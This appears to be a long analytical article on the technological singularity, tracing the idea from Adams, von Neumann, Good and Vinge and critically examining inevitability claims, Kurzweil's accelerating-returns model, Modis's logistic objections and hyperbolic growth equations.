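# The technological singularity: claims that it is inevitable and that prediction fails beyond it

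## The claims and where they came from

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that human affairs cannot continue as before. Most people who expect one think it will be caused by superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. They usually expect this mind to be a computer program, though writers have also proposed networks of people and machines, brains linked directly to computers, and humans with biologically improved intellects. Believers often also claim that the singularity is inevitable and that nobody living before it can foresee what comes after.

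Neither addition follows from the basic idea. Someone can think it likely that machines will one day outthink people without thinking it guaranteed, and someone who does think it guaranteed can still expect to know a fair amount about the aftermath. Whether a transformation is possible or likely, whether it is inevitable, and whether people can know anything about what follows are separate questions, and an argument that settles one may not settle the others.

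### Singularitarians and transhumanists

A singularitarian expects a singularity and treats it as the central fact about the future. A transhumanist believes that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease, and limited memory and reasoning. Outsiders tend to conflate the two. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's 2015 profile of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes transhumanists as people who share an expectation of drastic technological change, which could converge on the Singularity.

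Insiders define transhumanism differently. Max More, whose 1990 essay set out the modern philosophy, opens *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), a collection of the movement's main texts, with a definition. He says transhumanists share a belief in progress, "its possibility and desirability, not its inevitability". He adds that no specific prediction is essential to the philosophy and that transhumanists disagree about the rate, shape and risks of change. Some expect a singularity, while others expect technology to advance at different speeds in different sectors, speeding up and slowing down with economic and social conditions. He is defending the movement against its critics, so he has an interest in a modest definition. It still fits the movement's aims well enough, since a person can want a longer life and a better memory without having a view on whether machines will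 overtake people.

One can also be a singularitarian without caring much about human betterment. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised an online symposium on the Singularity. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. A two-week open debate followed that September on the mailing list of the Extropians, the transhumanist group around More. One of the 13 commenters, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, took a position far from More's programme of self-improvement. He announced that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity, and that he would side with the new minds if he had to choose.

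### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, often because its value goes to infinity. Physicists use the word for places where the equations of a theory break down, such as the centre of a black hole. People applied similar language to human life well before they applied it to computers. *What is the Singularity?*, from the futurist group Transpolitica, quotes the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell on "singular points", among them a rock balanced on a mountainside and a little word that sets the world fighting. Prediction fails at such a point because an imperceptible push decides which of two valleys the rock rolls into. Maxwell was describing sensitivity to small causes, though, not accelerating technology.

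In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the idea of acceleration to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to thought, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

A remark by the mathematician John von Neumann connects the word "singularity" with accelerating technology, but it survives only at second hand. In a 1958 memorial essay, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue. (More dates the conversation itself to 1958, but von Neumann died in 1957.) Ulam's account is one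 sentence long, gives no argument, and does not mention intelligent machines.

The argument about self-improving machines comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. No one had built one by the end of the century, which counts against his date but leaves his claim about the explosion untested.

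In 1983, the computer scientist and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge developed these scattered thoughts into what Fisher and Severini describe as the first published claim that a technological singularity was inevitable. He held that one could be more certain of the event than of the technical process leading to it, which "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important".

Most later authors cite *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper Vinge gave at a NASA symposium. *Technological Singularity* names four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent in their own right, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Having several routes made Vinge more confident, although by his own account the first three all depend on continued progress in computer hardware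 and so could fail together. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge quoted both Ulam and Good, and he noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

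### What the word means

By the late 1990s people were using "singularity" for so many things that its own enthusiasts complained. Bostrom's contribution to Hanson's symposium, which More and Vita-More reprint, separates three claims. Verticality is the claim that at some point technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability, or the prediction horizon, is the claim that there is a time beyond which people can predict nothing except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third proved false, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom regarded this as a question about words, worth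 settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

It is possible to accept some of the claims and reject others, and the symposium's contributors described nearly every combination. Bostrom thought that the first two might both hold and the third fail. He also imagined a world with mature nanotechnology, machinery that assembles products molecule by molecule, but no superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by present standards, but the design problems would be so large that he would not call it a singularity. More took the opposite case. He had no doubt that human-level machine intelligence would arrive, but he expected further large gains to take years, decades or even centuries, and the new minds to work at the pace of the companies and institutions around them. He called this a "Surge". Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, argued that prediction can fail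 even if neither of the other two claims holds. He wrote that most people already have no relevant model of the civilisation they live in, so for them the point beyond which prediction fails has arrived.

Chislenko's example shows that, under the third definition, whether a singularity happens depends on who is looking and when. Bostrom (1997) had raised this objection a year earlier, in a message titled *Re: Black Goo*, replying to a correspondent who defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. If Bostrom found a way to say something meaningful about the future of intelligence, then for him there would be no singularity, even in a world with explosive growth in computing power and every other outward sign of one. It would be odd to treat an event that depends on one person's understanding as the central fact of history. Vinge gave a milder account in his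 replies to the symposium, explaining that he had borrowed the term from general relativity, for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He denied that anything need become infinite.

Yudkowsky proposed a different division nine years later, in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He described schools of thought, each with its own reasoning, a core claim and a strong claim.

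The accelerating change school, for which Yudkowsky's leading example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology helps produce more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones (growth at a constant percentage rate), so forecasters can date new inventions with fair precision. The event horizon school, advocated by Vinge, holds that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because foreseeing what a superior mind will do takes a mind at least as good. The intelligence explosion school descends from Good and includes Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that improving intelligence creates a feedback loop, because greater intelligence can be used to improve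 intelligence further. Its strong claim is that this loop runs away and quickly produces superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's main point is that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who describes 2099 by extending Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. This contradicts both the strong event horizon claim, which rules out such predictions, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, since progress should leave the old curve once faster minds are driving it. The claims of exact dates, a runaway intelligence explosion and an unpredictable future therefore cannot all be true.

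His schools do not map neatly onto Bostrom's claims. Verticality describes speed at some moment, and either a smooth curve or a sudden runaway could produce it. There are other definitions too. Sandberg (2009), a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, reviewed the rival definitions and the mathematical models behind them, and Fisher and Severini count nine overlapping conceptions in a later version of his survey. One is an inflexion point, when progress is at its fastest and starts to slow down, so an author can believe in this kind of singularity and expect calmer times after it. More recently, the philosopher David Thorstad has described the singularity as a fundamental discontinuity in human history, beyond which humanity's fate depends largely on how people deal with artificial agents. This definition keeps the discontinuity but not the claim that prediction fails beyond it, since it already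 names what will matter most afterwards.

Yudkowsky said that the event horizon is the original meaning of the word "singularity" and that Vinge coined the word, but Vinge credited von Neumann.

### How certain the claim is

Believers also differ in how certain they are. Some make a strong inevitability claim, that the transformation will happen whatever people choose. Others make a conditional claim, that it will happen if it is technically possible, or if nothing on a stated list of obstacles intervenes. The weakest claim is that it is probable.

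Yudkowsky's contribution to the 1998 symposium makes about the strongest form of the claim. He wrote that a singularity "happens to everyone and it will happen to us", and by "everyone" he meant every intelligent species in the cosmos. He held that each passes through savagery, civilisation and science into singularity, whether or not its members accept the idea, and that humans could not avoid theirs. He presented this under the heading of facts, though he had observed no other species going through the process, and he noted in parentheses beside the heading that English lacks a word for "informed guess". He also wrote that some species destroy themselves first, by nuclear war or runaway technology, and called that the only way out. His claim is therefore weaker than saying that nothing could prevent a singularity.

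Vinge's best-known sentence is conditional: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He allowed that philosophical arguments against machine minds, such as those of John Searle and Roger Penrose, might be right. He also thought single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers assumed, which would leave the hardware of 1992 some ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In either case, he thought, hardware progress would level off early in the twenty-first century and no machine would ever wake up. But he ruled out the possibility that people would hold back from something they could build, because competition between them is too strong. Later in the same essay he drops the condition and calls the singularity "an inevitable consequence of humans' natural competitiveness" and of what technology makes possible. A reader who sees only that later passage will think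 he considered the singularity unconditionally inevitable.

By 1998 Vinge had moved the other way. In his reply to the symposium, he called superhuman intelligence "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued. He admitted that Yudkowsky's piece resonated strongly with him emotionally, and he took that as a reason for care. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies had benefited from pairing a "Good Thing" with an "Inevitable Tide of Time", whether or not their claims were true, but added that the pairing is sometimes correct.

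Bostrom treats the singularity as probable rather than inevitable. In 1998 he described it as "just one of the more likely scenarios", although *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) had already outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. As Fisher and Severini summarise it, his later essay on the future of humanity (Bostrom, 2009) made the arrival of a "posthuman" condition depend on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both likely but neither guaranteed. The same essay discusses disasters that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its prospects, any of which would presumably end those trends.

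More has claimed that no transhumanist believes in genuine inevitability of the kind often attributed to Hegel and Marx. That is hard to reconcile with statements by Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. Yudkowsky's statement appeared in a symposium to which More also contributed, and Kurzweil, whom More treats as an example of transhumanist forecasting, has called the Singularity humanity's "destiny".

Fisher and Severini use these differences to map the present debate about AI. They call people "transformationalists" if they expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics" if they doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing. Strong transformationalists treat the change as the fixed direction of history, while weak ones treat it as probable. Weak skeptics also want to forecast technology over the long run but dispute the speed or the shape of the curve. Strong skeptics,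 such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that such long-range forecasts either cannot be made meaningfully or deserve little attention compared with nearer ones. On this view, the camps differ less over engineering than in their assumptions about whether intelligence needs a biological basis, how far ahead one can sensibly look, and what long-run path invention takes.

Fisher and Severini's classification is useful but imprecise in places. Their summary defines the whole transformationalist camp by the word "inevitably", which fits only its strong wing. They also put Vinge in that wing, but his 1993 arguments belong there only if one overlooks the "if". They suspect that the weak position borrows more from the strong one than its holders admit. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* rejects the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relies on surveys of experts, but those experts may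 already have absorbed singularitarian ideas. About two thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and in the more recent survey only 31 per cent of those asked replied. This is a good reason to distrust the survey results, but it does not show that the respondents got their views from Vinge.

The strong claim has moved from mailing lists into the companies that build AI. Fisher and Severini quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 of a technological future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". They find the same confidence in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman distances himself from the singularitarian label, but they read him as treating exponential growth as beyond doubt, sometimes as a built-in property of technology and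 sometimes as the result of demand, falling costs and inventors' incentives.

Altman and Suleyman say a good deal about what they think is coming. Vinge's position was stranger. In 1983 he was surer that the singularity would arrive than of how it would, and in 1993 he described it as the point where "our old models must be discarded". But any confidence that it will arrive has to rest on some of those old models, such as models of how machines improve or how rivals compete. It is unclear how someone can be sure of an event based on theories that, by his own account, fail when it happens.

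## Extrapolating accelerating progress

The oldest argument for a singularity extrapolates from the historical record. Proponents find a quantity whose growth has long been accelerating, conclude that it obeys a law, and project that law forward until the result is unlike anything in the record. To call this result inevitable, they must show both that the quantity had to grow and that it will keep growing, and historical data alone cannot show either.

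### Adams and the doubling of coal

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), Henry Adams used coal to argue that progress was accelerating. He estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against steamships. A traveller in 1905 could cross the ocean on a steamship of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough.

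He then applied the ratio to periods for which he had no figures. He assumed a ten-year doubling back to 1820 and suggested 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, since "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He extended a similar rate back to 1400. By the end of the chapter he was describing the law as "definite and constant as any law of mechanics", applying it to thought as well as engines, and predicting that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. The ratio did not hold even for steamships. Doubling every ten years from 1905 gives a liner of 3.8 million horsepower by 1975, far more than any ship ever built.

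Adams used the law to calculate dates in an essay he wrote in 1909, published posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). He divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, was the square root of the length of the one before. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years led to a Mechanical Phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase of about seventeen and a half years would end in 1917, and an Ethereal Phase of about four years would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted until 2000 instead, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

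These dates depend on Adams having counted in years, whereas a law of nature gives the same predictions in any unit. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the same rule applied to months gives an Electric Phase of five years. It would have ended in 1905, before he wrote the essay.

Adams was less sure how the acceleration would end than that it was happening. He opened the 1904 chapter by warning that "images are not arguments", and he accepted that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth. In 1909 he thought the last phase might lead to an indefinitely long stationary period, as John Stuart Mill had expected.

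### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from computing, as Adams had from coal, and proposed a mechanism for the acceleration. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. People use the better tools from each stage to build the next, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. In a second feedback, people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which makes the growth rate rise too.

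He sets this out in a small model, where V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, which gives exponential growth. He then adds N, total spending on computation, and assumes that it also grows exponentially. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to N, so it keeps rising, which he calls double exponential growth. In the solution he prints, the exponent rises with the square of time, but his equations give even faster growth. The acceleration follows from his assumptions, so the conclusion depends on whether a given amount of effort keeps producing the same percentage improvement.

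As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his line curved upwards. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

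The machines belong to five successive kinds of hardware, which Kurzweil calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve: it grows slowly, then fast, then levels off as it exhausts its potential. But each time one began to level off, engineers moved to another, and together the S-curves formed a continuing exponential. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Critics point out that growing things run out of resources, as rabbits do in a new habitat. Kurzweil answers that an evolutionary process draws on its own growing order and on the variety around it, which are "relatively unbounded", and that computing would not approach the physical limits of matter and energy within the century.

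In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) extends the pattern from computers to the whole history of the universe. He divides that history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a last epoch in which the universe "wakes up". Fisher and Severini report that he calls the growth of order "the ultimate story of our world" and expects intelligence to spread from Earth and reorganise the matter of the universe for computation. He places the Singularity near the end of this sequence, in 2045, when he says people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes him as treating the law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable, not merely likely.

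His own account of the mechanism does not support that. The second feedback works only if people keep spending more, and the succession of S-curves continues only if somebody finds a new paradigm each time. He acknowledges that every point on his graphs represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and finds it remarkable that such chaos produces smooth trends. But a smooth trend can still depend on what people do. Even if the law holds for computers, it supports only the conditional claim that progress continues if effort and invention continue. Showing that they must continue would require a separate argument.

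### Two curves that start alike

Exponential growth follows X(t) = X₀e^(rt), where X₀ is the starting value and r the growth rate. Logistic growth follows X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling and t₀ the moment when X reaches half of it. The percentage growth rate of the logistic curve is r(1 − X/M), which is almost exactly r while X is tiny compared with M, so the two curves start out nearly the same.

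A quantity that starts at 1 might double every period forever, or it might follow a logistic curve with the same intrinsic growth rate and a ceiling of 100.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic growth over the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 96% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 93% |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 86% |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 76% |
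| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 61% |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 44% |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 28% |

After three periods, the quantity has grown about eightfold and the curves differ by less than 7 per cent. If the measurements have errors of 10 per cent, nobody can tell which curve the quantity is following. Telling the curves apart is even harder in practice, because an analyst who does not know the true growth rate r can fit a slightly slower exponential, which removes most of the difference. After eight periods, the exponential has reached 256 and the other curve is approaching its ceiling.

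An exponential curve can be distinguished from a logistic one by its growth rate. The exponential's percentage rate stays constant, while the logistic's falls steadily as the quantity grows and has roughly halved by the time the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Detecting this decline requires accurate measurements over four or five doublings, or independent knowledge of the ceiling, such as the number of people who could ever buy a product. A high correlation does not help. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) criticizes Kurzweil for presenting R² as a mark of quality on his fits, although it can be close to perfect for a curve that describes the data badly.

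### Modis's objection and Kurzweil's answer

The milestone charts at the start of Kurzweil's book rest on data that Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, had collected for two articles on the growth of complexity. Modis concluded from the same milestones that the world was near the middle of an S-curve.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that natural growth follows logistic curves, and that anything that looks exponential is the early part of one. He fitted both exponential and logistic curves to the amount of change each milestone brought, from the Big Bang to the internet, and the logistic fit was slightly better. He admits that this is weak evidence, and in his earlier review he wrote that the uncertainties were too great to take the fits seriously. The two fits give very different forecasts. With the present set at 2000, the exponential fit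 puts new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. The logistic fit puts the next milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146, and the peak rate of change in the mid-1990s.

Modis also tried to estimate how far off the ceilings are. Kurzweil often refers to the "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis points out that a pure exponential has no knee, because the bend moves when the vertical scale changes. He therefore defined the knee as the moment when growth begins to have a serious impact on society, and looked for it in American oil production, world population and Moore's Law. In his 2012 version, the knee came at between 7 and 13 per cent of the final ceiling, so later growth could be by a factor of 14 at most. In 2006, using a looser factor of 100, he calculated that computers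 would never exceed about 10²⁵ operations per second, whereas Kurzweil forecast 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

This estimate is much weaker than the general point about S-curves. It rests on only three cases, and for one of them, Moore's Law, Modis had to assume a nearby ceiling to calculate how near the ceiling was. If a curve shows no slowdown yet, we can infer that its ceiling is at least several times the present level, but we cannot infer an upper limit.

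Kurzweil has two answers to the S-curve objection. The first is that one paradigm succeeds another. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, replying to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he wrote that adding more machines to his graphs makes the exponential trend clearer and shows the individual S-curves inside it. His second answer is that the overall curve will level off, but too long after the Singularity to matter in practice. Modis replies that a succession of S-curves can itself lie within a larger S-curve. The stable chemical elements were discovered in four phases and Italy's railways were built in three waves, and in both cases the total levelled off.

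Modis and Kurzweil could both be right about this. Modis's examples show that new paradigms do not guarantee endless growth, and Kurzweil's graph shows that growth need not end soon after one paradigm is exhausted. Deciding between them for computing would require knowing how many more paradigms physics and engineering allow, which neither man's curve shows. Four past changes of hardware make a fifth more plausible but not certain.

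### Choosing what to count

Computer speed can be measured, but the milestones used to extend the law back to the Big Bang depend on somebody's judgement of which events mattered. Modis assembled 302 of them from 15 timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters. He acknowledges that only twelve of the timelines were independent, that he supplied the dates for one himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses. He took some of the weaker data from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. According to Modis, Kurzweil added Modis's own average of the other series to the collection and presented the result as evidence from 15 independent sources.

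The way Kurzweil draws the chart creates a further problem. It is a log-log plot, with powers of ten on both axes, one showing how long ago an event happened and the other how long it took for the next event to follow. A straight line down to the corner can mean simply that each gap is a fixed fraction of the event's age, even though it looks like a law. If the fraction is a half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by one 500 years ago, then 250, then 125, and so on, with infinitely many events before the present. The rate of events then becomes infinite at a particular date, which never happens with exponential growth. That date is whatever the chart-maker chose as "now". Veneer Magazine objects that growth plotted in this way always seems about to rise to infinity "just about now".

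Kurzweil's chart stops some decades before the present. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) extended the line to the month before the article appeared and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil's *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* answers a similar criticism by saying that "singularity" refers to the event horizon around a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see, and not to a point of infinity. This clarifies the metaphor but does not explain why the line fails when extended.

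Modis thinks hindsight could by itself account for the exponential pattern in both his own data and Kurzweil's. People know more about recent events than distant ones, so any list of important events will include more recent events than distant ones. An acquaintance told Modis that he should have included Facebook, which she considered as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone will have heard of either in a thousand years. If hindsight does explain the pattern, the milestones are not evidence of acceleration.

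Numerical trends can suffer from the same bias. Alexander Chislenko, writing in the 1998 symposium, observed that forecasters had worried first about the population explosion, then plotted energy use, then looked to expansion into space, and finally moved on to computer memory and speed. Growth in population and energy use had slowed before they moved on, but expansion into space had not yet had time to slow. He thought people naturally watch whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to peak, and that all of history then looks like preparation for that growth. He and his son once calculated when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Chislenko concluded that a projection without an analysis of mechanisms is not a law, a distinction that Karl Popper had applied to theories of history in general.

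Some critics doubt that technological progress has accelerated. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann (2008) compares the changes he has seen with those his grandmother saw. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen computers spread, reproductive medicine change and men walk on the Moon. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, antibiotics, most vaccines and the first computers. During her lifetime, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann attributes the steep rise in productivity since about 1750 to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, and denies that this rise measures technological progress.

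But Nordmann chose his list too. One reader who at first agreed with him began listing what had changed since about 1957 and ended up with dozens of items, from heart pacemakers and container shipping to satellite navigation. Counting innovations gives no firm answer either. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* reports the physicist Jonathan Huebner's claim that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on how one measures it. A result that shifts by 43 years with the choice of measure is hardly better evidence than Kurzweil's milestones. Child mortality is the best evidence in Nordmann's case, because it measures an effect on people's lives and nobody has to decide which inventions count. It shows that some of the largest gains came early, but not that technology as a whole has slowed.

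### What it costs to keep a curve going

A better test compares progress with the effort that went into it. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb did this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate that research produces divided by the number of researchers, adjusted for pay, and found that it halves about every 13 years for the American economy as a whole. In their best-known case, computer chips, keeping up the usual doubling of density had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

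This bears on Kurzweil's model, which assumes that the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the resources people put in. If research effort stands in for his spending on computation, an eighteenfold increase in effort should have made the growth rate eighteen times higher, but in the chip industry it only kept the rate from falling.

Progress can nevertheless keep its pace while research productivity falls, because the growth rate is research productivity multiplied by effort. If productivity halves every 13 years and effort doubles in the same time, which takes an increase of about 5.5 per cent a year, growth continues at a constant percentage rate and the curve remains exponential. If effort grew faster than that, the growth rate would rise. The findings are therefore compatible with decades of further exponential progress, and with much more if machines can do the research. But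 for the period they cover, they rule out the idea that progress sustains itself without ever larger efforts. Nordmann noticed that Moore's Law similarly depended on effort. It predicted the development of chips so well partly because the industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to meet it, which the industry could have stopped doing.

### How both curves have fared

Kurzweil's formula fits his twentieth-century data. Extended to 2025, it gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card launched in January 2025 at $1,999, or about $1,100 in 2001 dollars. By the company's specifications, it performs about 10¹⁴ ordinary 32-bit calculations per second, or 3.4 × 10¹⁵ on the most generous count, which uses very low-precision numbers and skips zeros. The formula is therefore too high by a factor of roughly 15 to 500. Starting from the formula's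 value for 2000, computing power per dollar doubled every 15 to 20 months on average, while in the formula the doubling time shrinks from over 14 months to under 11. This rough comparison of one card with one curve suggests that rapid exponential growth continued without the predicted increase in the growth rate.

Modis's forecasts for chips were too low. In 2012 he expected three more generations of Moore's Law, with transistors per processor increasing less than eightfold. Nvidia's largest chip that year had 7.1 billion transistors, and the one in the RTX 5090 has about 92 billion, a thirteenfold increase. The comparison is loose because Modis's data were for Intel's microprocessors rather than graphics chips. The increase is well above his limit, though the doubling time of roughly three and a quarter years is slower than the classic two-year pace.

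Modis's forecast for the internet was worse. In the same chapter he wrote that American use had already reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent of the population, but it has since passed 90 per cent. He allowed for a new phase of growth after a decade or so of slow progress, and he expected large increases eventually in Africa, China and India. But if we treat any quantity that passes its ceiling as having begun another S-curve, no result could count against the method. Modis himself makes this objection to Kurzweil's endless succession of paradigms.

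S-curves can forecast well when enough of the growth has already happened. Modis fitted one to the share of American deaths due to AIDS, using data up to 1988, when many people feared runaway growth. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 2.3 per cent, which it nearly reached by 1994. The actual figures followed the curve until growth ended in about 1995. Deaths then declined as medication improved. World population shows how badly the method can go wrong. His logistic curve levelled off at about 9 billion people when fitted to the twentieth century, but at 1.75 trillion when fitted to the two thousand years since Christ. He gave the larger figure an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent, which is far too small to explain the difference. He also extended his milestone curve to the cosmos, as Kurzweil had done, and inferred from its symmetry that the universe would end in about 15 billion years.

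In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis saw none of the new milestones that the exponential trend required in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He still expected the next around 2033 and thought it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The three missing milestones count against the exponential version of his curve, at least if one accepts his judgement of what qualifies. His own date is less secure, because someone compiling the list today could reasonably include the AI systems of the 2020s as a milestone that arrived ahead of the logistic schedule. Whether they are as significant as the steam engine or the origin of life is also a matter of judgement.

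## Growth curves that reach infinity at a date

Most authors use "singularity" as a figure of speech, but in models of hyperbolic growth it is literal, because the modeled quantity becomes infinite at a calculable date. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger. People often confuse this with exponential growth. Fisher and Severini, for instance, describe the original idea of the Singularity as exponential progress approaching something like a vertical limit, but exponential curves have no such limit.

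### How an equation reaches infinity

Suppose that a quantity x grows according to

dx/dt = k·x^(1+ε)

where k is a positive constant and ε is zero or more. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^ε. If ε is zero, this rate is always k and the growth is exponential. If ε is above zero, the rate rises with x.

To solve the equation for ε above zero, put everything involving x on one side, x^(−1−ε) dx = k dt, and integrate from the starting value x₀ at time 0:

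x₀^(−ε) − x^(−ε) = ε·k·t

Rearranging gives

x(t) = 1/(x₀^(−ε) − ε·k·t)^(1/ε)

The bracket shrinks steadily as time passes. When it reaches zero, x is infinite, and this happens at

t* = 1/(ε·k·x₀^ε)

With x₀ = 1, k = 0.02 and ε = 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.02t), which reaches infinity after 50 years. If ε = 0 instead, the solution is x = e^(0.02t), which is finite at every date.

| Years elapsed | Exponential (ε = 0) | Hyperbolic (ε = 1) | Hyperbolic growth rate per year |
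|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. There are infinitely many doublings, but their lengths add up to only 50 years. In general, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before.

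For any ε above zero, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, but that date depends heavily on the size of ε. In the same example, ε = 0.1 puts infinity 500 years away and ε = 0.01 puts it 5,000 years away. When ε = 0.01, each doubling is only 0.7 per cent shorter than the one before, so nobody could distinguish the curve from an exponential using a few doublings of real data.

A rising growth rate does not by itself make a quantity reach infinity at a finite date. For example, e^(t²) has a growth rate of 2t, which rises forever, but it is finite at every date. Kurzweil's law, as he published it, also has a rising growth rate and stays finite, so his curve does not become infinite at his Singularity of 2045.

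### Doomsday, Friday 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students applied hyperbolic growth to world population in a paper in *Science*. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from the usual assumption in biology that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow a logistic curve. But humans can communicate and form coalitions, and *Doomsday* suggests that a large enough coalition acts almost as a single player in a game against nature. More people might then mean better living conditions and faster growth per head.

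They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. This is the hyperbolic solution with ε = 1/0.99, or just over 1, so the growth rate of the population was roughly proportional to its size. The curve missed the historical estimates by about 7 per cent on average.

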